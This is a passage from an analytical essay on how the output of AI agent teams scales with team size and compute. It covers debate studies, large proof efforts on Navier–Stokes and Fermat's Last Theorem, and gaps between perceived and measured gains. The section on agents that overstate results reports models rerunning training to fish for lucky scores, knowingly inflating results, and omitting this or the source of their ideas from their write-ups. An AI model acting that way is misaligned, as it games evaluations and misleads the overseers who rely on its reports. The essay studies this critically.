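A single agent clearly outperformed the teams at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens three of the five kinds of team were within a point of the single agent. The word "outperform" in the paper's title therefore fits the middle budgets best, and "match" would be fairer at 10,000 tokens. At 100 tokens most teams did better than a single agent, but the models had too few tokens to produce any useful reasoning.

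The budgets were upper limits that a model didn't have to reach. With a budget of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only about 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning when it worked alone, while the sequential team wrote about twice as many. The single agent still scored 33.1% and the team 28.7%, so the unequal token use strengthens the result in this case. The team looked into about twice as many people, places and other entities, and often drifted from the question.

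With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the ordinary single agent on MuSiQue by 3 to 5 points at every limit of 500 tokens or more. Part of this lead may come from the same tendency to think only briefly when working alone. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to compare interpretations of the question before answering, debate's lead shrank to between 0 and 3 points.

They also deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B with a limit of 1,000 tokens. When they masked 70% of the words or replaced them with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent, as they had predicted. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. Irrelevant sentences are closer to what fills an agent's context after hours of work, so the experiment is weaker evidence for using teams on long tasks than the headline suggests. None of the agents had tools and the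 questions were short, so the findings may not carry over to research or programming, where a single agent can run out of context.

### Anthropic's research system, 2025

Anthropic reported its early success with teams in web research. On its internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

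The single agent was not given the team's token budget, which was nearly four times its own if Anthropic's general averages apply to this test. It might not have been able to use that many tokens easily, because the system cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. At the time, a team was a practical way to use more tokens than one context could hold. Newer models have larger context windows and can summarise their own work, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

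Token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in BrowseComp scores, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95%. This correlation can't show what would happen if a single agent received more tokens. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget, so a token's value depended on which model used it.

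### The confound in a search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more recent comparison whose raw numbers look superlinear. Researchers gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and a machine each, and told them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview:

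| | Independent agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

The team found 12.7 times as many flaws with 4.2 times the tokens, which is three times as many flaws per token and gives an exponent of 1.8.

But the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, while the team could look anywhere. About half of the team's flaws were outside those directories. Code that few people have checked may contain more flaws that are easy to find. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core directories, the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

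That judgement is rough. Even half of the 266 flaws over 27 million tokens is 4.9 per million, about one and a half times the independent agents' rate, and some of those tokens were used to search elsewhere. But each method was run only once, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. An equal comparison would let independent agents search the same code for 27 million tokens.

The team also found flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run, so doubling the tokens about doubled the number of flaws found. If earlier discoveries had made later ones easier, the rate should have risen, unless the remaining flaws were also getting harder to find. The agents did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such teams to beat uncoordinated search in future, but this run doesn't yet show that they do.

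The team and the independent agents had only 12 flaws in common. The team therefore missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times the tokens. A company that wants secure software has good reason to use both methods, regardless of which is cheaper per flaw.

### A mixed team that beats equal compute

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a team can beat one agent with similar compute. Its mathematics and physics team combined o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose older models because newer ones get almost everything right on several of the tests.

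The team first worked through 15 competition problems as practice. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcript and proposed changes to the roles, the order of discussion or which agents received which messages. The researchers kept ten strategies that worked well together and then stopped all learning. On a new problem, the team runs all ten, and each produces an answer with a written argument. o3-mini then checks the arguments for errors and picks the best-supported answer.

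A second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, learned its own strategies for questions of knowledge and logic. These are the average accuracies on five tests for the first team and three for the second:

| | Maths and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member, one attempt | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| Three copies of one model, same strategies | 56.0% | 70.9% |
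| One agent, about equal compute | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selector among the members' own answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Mixed team | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| Perfect selector among the team's ten answers | 75.2% | 87.9% |

For the equal-compute comparison, a single model played every part in all ten strategies, one after another. The mixed team beat it by 8 points in maths and physics but by less than 1 point in knowledge and logic. Pappu and colleagues call the compute approximately equal but don't give token totals. The single model wasn't the best choice for every test, but picking the best of their three single-agent methods for each maths and physics test raises the average only to 60.1%, so the team's lead there is fairly secure.

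The lead seems to come more from mixing models than from having several agents. Three copies of o3-mini with the same strategies scored 56.0%, slightly less than a single o3-mini filling all the roles. However, the copies were at a disadvantage because the strategies suited the mixed team. For example, one strategy gives DeepSeek less influence when its reasoning keeps differing from the other models'.

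The mixture solved a mathematics competition problem that all three models first got wrong. No selector could have found the right answer among their first attempts. In discussion, o3-mini found the right method but counted five prime numbers instead of six. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked the rest, and the team gave the right answer, 3,840.

Beating the perfect selector is impressive, but the selector chose from only one attempt by each member, while the team produced ten answers after long discussions. More independent attempts would also have produced some new correct answers. Pappu and colleagues did not compare the team with a large set of independent attempts using the same total compute, with the same judge choosing among them. In their closest comparison, a vote among ten attempts by the strongest model scored 55.4%.

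The result doesn't show a superlinear gain either. The team of three was only 1.37 times as accurate as its best member, which scored 48.8%, and a threefold rise was impossible because it would have exceeded 100%.

### Whether agents can recognise correct reasoning

Pappu and colleagues suggest that teams help most when agents can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. Psychologists who study human groups call this demonstrability. A proof that a number is even is demonstrable because anyone can follow the steps, while a hunch about a historical date is not. Without demonstrability, a discussion is as likely to make agents abandon the right answer as adopt it.

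To measure demonstrability, they had ten other models judge pairs of arguments from the team, one leading to a right answer and one to a wrong answer. The judges chose the argument for the right answer in 42% of pairs on a physics test, the lowest share, and in 69% on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the highest. The team's lead over its best member was 6 points on the physics test and 29 on AIME. Across all eight tests, the rank correlation between demonstrability and the team's lead was 0.90, where 1 would mean the tests fell in the same order on both measures.

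The link is weaker once compute is equal. When the team is compared with the equal-compute agent instead of the best member's single attempt, the correlation over the same eight tests falls to about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance with so few tests. On AIME 2026, where arguments were easiest to judge, the single agent with equal compute scored 68.5% and the team 71.2%. A single agent can also recognise its own good arguments if it produces enough of them. Demonstrability may therefore predict how much extra attempts and checking will help, whether one agent or several do them.

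The scores also cluster near 50%, the level expected from guessing. The judges were small or old models, and stronger ones might rank the tests differently. The idea is still plausible and fits the better record of teams on tasks with a reliable verifier. To test it properly, researchers would have to vary how easy the reasoning is to check on one task and see whether the team's advantage changed.

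### A test for compounding

A test of whether teamwork compounds has to separate it from everything else that comes with a larger team. This takes five arms:

- One agent gets the full budget. It may clear its context and restart from its best result.
- Independent agents split the budget, and a scorer picks their best result.
- Self-revising agents work separately too, but reread their own notes whenever a team would exchange messages.
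- Placebo agents receive notes of the same length from agents that are working on an unrelated task.
- Communicating agents read one another's notes.

All the arms need the same model, tools, advice and total number of verifier calls. Notes count against the budget both when they are written and when they are read. The self-revision and placebo arms are worth including because, on short questions, most of debate's apparent gain came from models rereading their own answers. The ARC-AGI-3 tests with longer solo runs and split move allowances covered part of this design on two games.

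The researchers should use at least five team sizes, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They should also vary the total budget separately from the size. With total budgets of 32, 64 and 128 million tokens, for example, a team of eight would get 4, 8 or 16 million per agent. They can then fit

log Y = a + β log N + γ log B

where Y is the result, N the number of agents and B the total budget. The exponent β shows what happens when more agents share the same budget, and γ shows what happens when a team of the same size has more to spend. If each new agent brings its own budget, B grows in proportion to N, and the result grows with an exponent of β + γ.

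A superlinear gain from teamwork requires β + γ above 1 and β above 0. The second condition matters because γ can exceed 1 without any teamwork. On a task with a threshold, doubling one agent's compute may turn near-certain failure into success. If γ is 1.2 and β is −0.1, the result still grows faster than team size, but one agent with all the compute would do better.

The measured result should have plenty of room to grow, such as the number of bugs fixed in a project with thousands of them. Accuracy on questions that one agent already gets half right would be unsuitable, because it can at most double. Agents could run a visible set of tests as they work, and the researchers would count the fixes with a hidden set, so that code written only to pass the visible tests wouldn't count as a fix.

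The precision of the exponent depends largely on the spread of team sizes. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale. With a fixed budget per agent and ten runs at each of the five sizes, the 95% interval for β + γ is about ±0.14. Splitting the same 50 runs between teams of four and eight would give ±0.40, which is too wide to distinguish an exponent of 0.8 from one of 1.1. With 20 runs at each of the five sizes, the interval narrows to ±0.10. The interval should also account for the choice of tasks, since a few tasks can supply most of the successes.

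Twenty runs at each size would take 1,240 agents' worth of compute per arm, or 6,200 for all five arms. At $5 per agent, testing a single per-agent budget would cost $31,000. A laboratory could afford this, but the cost helps explain why published tests tend to have fewer arms, sizes or runs.

Different outcomes would support different explanations:

| Outcome on the hidden tests | What it supports |
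|---|---|
| One agent with the full budget does as well as the communicating team | The gain comes from extra compute |
| Independent agents do as well as the team | The gain comes from making several attempts and choosing the best |
| Self-revising agents do as well as the team | The gain comes from a second look at one's own work |
| Placebo agents do as well as the team | The gain comes from pauses or extra text, whatever the messages contain |
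| The team beats all four, and the interval for β + γ is below 1 | Communication helps, but with sublinear returns |
| The team beats all four by a growing factor, with the interval for β + γ above 1 and the interval for β above 0 | Teamwork compounds over the sizes tested |
| The team passes the last test only on the visible score | The agents are sharing ways to exploit the scorer |

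## Teams of hundreds and thousands of agents

A controlled experiment with up to 32 agents would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Companies have spent far more on single runs with hundreds or thousands of agents, but they wanted to solve a particular problem, not to measure how results grow with team size.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics.

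OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents worked in groups of various sizes and could send messages within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages.

The totals average 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents, or about three messages an hour. These averages are rough, because the totals may include other groups that worked on the problem. The messages can't all have reached every agent, because at 100 tokens each, 2.7 million messages would have filled a million-token context window 270 times.

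Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted. Willison calculates that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent.

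People made several important decisions. OpenAI's researchers began on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and on some easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, proving that such a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and later switched them to a further-trained version of the model.

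They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The winning group received such prompts. This arrangement resembles the sparse networks that kept Bakker's 32 agents from settling on one program too early, but nobody knows how much it contributed because no run left it out.

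Earlier mathematicians had also done much of the work. By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had made a version of the Euler equations break down by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. Their method needed an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on their work.

So did a rival effort by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who used several AI models to prove a related result about the Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, while Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means. The dispute matters for judging the effect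 of team size because an idea that came from outside the team can't be credited to its 10,000 agents.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so Claude agents at Anthropic had a known argument to follow when they formalised it in August 2026. They had to write out in Lean every step that a human reader would skip. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second formalisation by a much larger team:

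| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh of that |
| Model | Internal model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | The theorem in one line, and public Lean libraries | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch, definitions, public Lean libraries, and 47 lemmas from the first run |
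| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics | Git and a general-purpose database |
| Human direction | Occasional advice on priorities | None during the run |

The second run was 9.2 times as fast because the agents needed a third as many tokens and together wrote them 3.1 times as fast, at about 70 million an hour compared with 23 million. The saving in tokens probably came mostly from the newer model and the better starting material. Forty-seven lemmas are few compared with the 29,500 theorems in the first proof, but they may have been among the hard ones.

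The faster writing is more likely to be due to the larger team size, but speed grew much less than team size. If "dozens" means 50, twenty times as many agents wrote about three times as fast, which gives an exponent of 0.37. Many agents may have spent much of their time waiting for instructions or for Lean to check their work. The two models may also write at different speeds.

The first run shows a hint of compounding. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline in which the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by day 2, more than 10,000 by day 6 and 29,511 by the end, so the pace rose from about 1,000 theorems a day to about 4,000. Earlier results sometimes made later ones much easier. On day 10, an agent finished a step in just over two hours that the team had expected to take weeks, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

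But the agents decided how finely to split the work, so the later theorems may simply have been smaller. And even if progress did speed up because the agents could build on earlier results, one team's progress over time doesn't show what adding agents would do.

### How large teams coordinate

The first attempts to formalise the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that hosts the project, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The Prove2Me platform fixed this with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on.

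One agent can prove theorem A assuming statements B and C while two others are still proving B and C. Any agent can look up which statements still need a proof. Each statement and proof has its own file, so the agents don't have to edit the same text. Large parts of the argument can stay unproved until late. On the last evening, an agent proved the final missing statement, and the platform marked the whole theorem proved within a minute.

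If C is false, the proof of A is useless, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Two copies of a model can evidently catch each other's errors when they check in different ways.

For the second run, Martin and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the platform with general-purpose tools. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch in Git, a system that tracks versions of files and merges changes. Agents submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a Postgres database, which can handle simultaneous updates from 1,000 agents.

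The agents needed separate machines. Martin reports that when about 100 agents shared one machine, the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Ordinary software is harder to divide, because agents often need to change the same files. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that when two agents' changes conflicted, a worker would usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon its own. The company now has a neutral agent resolve conflicts. Files that many agents edited also grew so large that they slowed everyone down. Workers can now flag these files, which blocks further changes to them.

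Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which causes further collisions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work at the same time and 18 of them gave their Git branch the same name. In another, agents that shared a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

### Coordination from 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic varied team size in a test where agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of their proposed code changes made it into the shared version. The share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, teams of these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them.

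Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by staying out of each other's files, while Sonnet 5 agents merged theirs although they worked on shared files. A limit on team size measured with one model may therefore not hold for the next.

The test can't give an exponent for achievement, though, because merged changes measure coordination. A team can merge everything it writes and still produce a game nobody would want to play. All the games in the test were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

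### Two million agents on a social network

MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this population could do better than a single strong model. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields.

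The right answer appeared in at least one comment for 0.19% of the questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Most of the gap exists because 98.4% of the questions received no comments.

The other 35 questions received about three comments each, and four of the questions got a right answer. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 35 and Sonnet 4.6 solved seven. These differences are too small to mean much, because GPT-5.2 solved only three of the same questions in a second test.

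The comments were also unreliable as hints. About three-quarters were superficial or irrelevant. When the researchers removed explicit answers and showed the remaining comments to nine models, three did better on the questions, five did worse, and one showed no change.

Li and colleagues then tried much easier tasks. They posted 103 school maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three of these received no comments from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempted answers were right. In a counting game, an agent only had to read the last number and post the next one. Thirty-five of the 50 posts received no replies, and only 6 of the 17 replies continued the count correctly. Agents were also unresponsive elsewhere on MoltBook, where conversations rarely went beyond a single round of replies.

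Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not enough for collective intelligence. Their results support this, but don't show what two million agents could do if they all worked on one problem. No one had assigned the questions to the agents, so no agents worked on a typical question. OpenAI's 10,000 agents, by contrast, were all instructed to work on their problem.

### Why these runs don't give a scaling exponent

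Estimating an exponent requires results from at least two team sizes on the same task, with the same model and a known budget. The Euler run used about 100 agents and the Navier–Stokes run about 10,000, but they worked on different problems, and the larger team started with the smaller team's proof. OpenAI ran groups of different sizes, but gave them different prompts and doesn't report how the groups compared.

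The two Fermat runs had the same goal but used different models, tools and starting material, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of team size. The 100-agent runs on a shared machine don't isolate it either, because their failures reflect the hardware as much as the size of the team.

These runs do establish that very large teams can use a great deal of compute to produce a correct and difficult result within days. At the average rate of the Navier–Stokes agents, 100 agents would need about a year to write 130 billion tokens, and one agent would need about a century. Saving this time is a good reason to use a large team even if its returns are sublinear. A single agent would also take too long to be a practical equal-compute baseline at this scale.

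A hundred separate groups of 100 agents could have run instead, using the same compute over the same 88 hours. If one of them had found the proof, the group of 10,000 would have been unnecessary. This is a serious possibility, because ten teams of ten did better than one team of 100 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Fermat's Last Theorem would be a cheaper subject for such a comparison. Teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents could start from the same 60 statements and 47 lemmas, with separate machines and the same total budget. Researchers could score even an unfinished run by counting the statements proved. At the GPT-6 Astra price that Willison used, each run would cost about $100,000 for 2 billion output tokens.

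## Perceived gains and measured gains

When agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, a proof checker counts the statements they have finished. Most work can't be counted this way, so people judge a team by what they can see. Perceived capability is how able a system appears to be, based on users' impressions, agents' own reports, visible activity such as messages and lines of code, and any score the agents could see while they worked. Measured capability is how well the system does on held-out tests, or how much of its finished work other people accept.

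Perceived and measured gains can grow at different rates as a team gets larger. Suppose one agent reports 2 fixed bugs and a team of ten reports 30. A hidden test suite confirms both of the single agent's fixes but only 12 of the team's. Reported fixes grew 15-fold, an exponent of 1.18, while confirmed fixes grew sixfold, an exponent of 0.78.

### Developers who felt faster

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a large gap between the perceived and measured effects of AI assistance. The trial did not test teams of agents. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

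The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

Screen recordings showed developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The work may have felt quicker because it took less effort, though the trial can't confirm that.

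METR got different results in a second trial, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also ran several agents at once on different tasks, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

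More recent evidence also points to a speedup. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that METR examined internal data from Anthropic and found that the company's models are accelerating AI progress. Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of fast-takeoff forecasts, complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The 2025 trial therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI helps programmers now, but it does show that experienced people can be wrong about even the direction of an effect on their own work. That is a reason to distrust users' impressions of teams of agents too.

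### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

Measures of activity can also mislead. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply that experiments scaled with token use to the power of 0.10, and that each experiment used about 78 times as many tokens as before.

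The definitions make the ratio less clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, but it counts experiments per active experimenter. If agents help more people run experiments, that average understates the growth in total experiments. For example, if 40 people used to run 10 experiments each and 80 people now run 16 each, the average has grown 1.6-fold but the total has grown 3.2-fold.

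The 124 and the 1.6 also need to start from the same month for an exponent calculated from them to be meaningful, and they may not. OpenAI has tracked experiments since January 2025, but its median researcher still made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026.

Token use also started from a low base, so even modest increases produce large multiples. Working time gives a smaller multiple. By mid-August 2026, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. If agents contributed almost no working time at the start, total working time per person had grown 4.1-fold, and the exponent for experiments would be about 0.33. That is still well below 1, and this calculation counts an hour of agent time as equal to an hour of human time.

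There are several reasons why a count of experiments may understate progress:

- Experiments need computing power, so their number may barely rise even if agents speed up everything around them.
- An experiment that answers an important question counts the same as one that a bug ruined. Agents could improve the choice and quality of experiments without increasing the count.
- Agents also do other work. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. The time saved there may never show up as an extra experiment.

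The count may also overstate the agents' contribution. OpenAI notes that its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Counting completed tasks comes closer to measuring capability. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The earlier report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so even this kind of measure depends partly on one model's judgment of another's work.

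Agents also do much worse on OpenAI's own tasks than benchmark results suggest. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds that those from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the ones from OpenAI's internal data. Some of the gap could come from internal tasks that were impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

Software development more broadly shows a similar gap between activity and output. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI use increases lines of code more than tenfold but has a far smaller effect on the number of releases on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software. A release is a better sign of finished work than a line of code, although releases vary in size and may go unused.

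These figures show that token use and the amount of code can grow many times over while the results people want grow much less, so neither can be used to measure achievement in a scaling exponent. None of the figures compares teams of different sizes.

### A browser built in a week

In January 2026, Cursor announced that hundreds of agents running on GPT-5.2 had worked for about a week on a new web browser. Cursor reported in its post that they had written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, while its chief executive, Michael Truell, gave a figure of more than three million. Truell said that the browser "kind of works" and displayed simple websites quickly and largely correctly, but was still very far from matching established browsers.

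An outside developer then tried to compile the published version, got dozens of errors, and couldn't find a recent version that compiled cleanly. The project also relied on some existing open-source components, including parsers from the Servo browser project, although Truell had described the rendering engine as built from scratch. A Servo maintainer accepted that the agents had written a lot of original code but thought its design could never support a real browser engine.

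Cursor fixed the build soon afterwards. Willison then got the browser running and found that it displayed real pages legibly, with obvious glitches.

The broken build was partly a side effect of running so many agents. Cursor later explained that requiring every change to compile had slowed the whole team down, because agents waited for one another or all rushed to fix the same small mistake. It therefore tolerated a low, steady rate of errors while the agents made about 1,000 changes an hour. This makes the number of changes per hour a poor measure of how much working software there is at any moment, though tolerating errors may be a sensible way to run a large team if someone cleans up the code before release.

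The project did show that hundreds of agents could work on one codebase for a week and produce something that displays web pages. The effect of team size is unknown, because no smaller team tried the same thing. Researchers could measure it with the web platform tests, a public suite that browser makers use to check their products. They could have teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents each build a browser, keep some of the tests hidden from the agents, and count how many tests each browser passes.

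### Agents that overstate their results

People who can't check every line often rely on an agent's own summary. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI checked the agents' work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

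On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

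The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, even though the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye point out that the statements weren't directly untrue. A reader would have had to go through the experiments to find the problem, which takes away much of the time saved by having an agent do the research.

Newer models were not clearly more candid. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data, but it didn't say where the idea came from.

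Judging the finished work avoids some of these problems. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two case studies in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and they did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and held them to the standards it applies to people. The two best models scored 65% on average, which is impressive but leaves much for someone else to notice and fix.

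These were not tests of large teams. A team creates more opportunities for the same habits, because it produces more results to choose from and has more agents to vouch for them.

### How the best of 20 runs can look like progress

Suppose an agent proposes a training method that makes no difference. Models trained with or without it score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points from random variation. If twenty agents each try the method once and report only the best of their twenty scores, that score will be 75.6 on average.

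The average best score keeps rising with the number of agents:

| Agents, one run each | Average best score | Average when someone repeats the winning run | Chance that the best run beats one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 | 50% |
| 5 | 73.5 | 70 | 83% |
| 20 | 75.6 | 70 | 95% |
| 100 | 77.5 | 70 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 79.7 | 70 | 99.9% |

The last column follows from symmetry. If the new method is no better than the ordinary one, 20 runs of it and one ordinary run are all equally likely to score highest, so the ordinary run comes top one time in 21. A statistical test doesn't help unless it corrects for selecting the best run. A single run of a useless method passes a test at the 5% level one time in 20, but at least one of 20 runs passes 64% of the time.

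This differs from the genuine gain in best@k. If agents write 20 programs and a reliable verifier finds the fastest, that program will still be fast tomorrow. The selected score falls back only to the extent that the differences between scores were noise. If the true quality of the candidates has variance V and the noise has variance E, and both follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead that survives a new test is on average

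V / (V + E)

If the 20 methods do differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise stays at 3 points, the best run now scores 76.7 on average, 6.7 points above the average method. Only 4/13 of that lead comes from the method's quality, so a fresh run of the same method would score about 72.1. The team has found a better method but overestimated the improvement by more than a factor of three.

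Running the winner once more, on data that wasn't used to choose it, gives an unbiased estimate of its score. In this example the extra run adds only 5% to the work of the search, although a single run is still noisy and several would be better. The team has to accept the new result, because repeating the check until it comes out well would bias the estimate again. An early check is more important when agents share solutions, since a lucky or overfitted one can spread through the team, as it did among Bakker's 32 agents.

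### Agreement and publication

A large team can also review its own work, and five approvals in a log look more convincing than one. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound results and 30% of flawed ones, and half of all results are sound. One approval raises the probability that a result is sound from 50% to 75%. Five independent approvals would raise it to 99.6%. But if the reviewers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, five approvals still raise it only to 75%. With real copies, the probability falls between these two figures, and their approvals are stronger evidence when they check in different ways, as two reviewers did in the Fermat project.

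The written record rarely shows how independent the reviewers were. Five fluent explanations of why a result is right may all contain the same error in slightly different words, especially if the agents have debated the result.

Companies then choose which projects to announce. If a company tries 20 ambitious projects and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Someone who hears only about the successes will greatly overestimate the next project's chance of success, even if every announcement is accurate.

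This kind of selection does not affect the correctness of a result verified by a proof checker. The Navier–Stokes proof is correct however many other attempts failed, but it is weak evidence of how often a team of 10,000 agents would solve a problem of that difficulty. OpenAI disclosed some of the information needed to estimate that rate by reporting that its agents had also tried the other open Millennium problems.

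## What the returns mean for forecasts and safety tests

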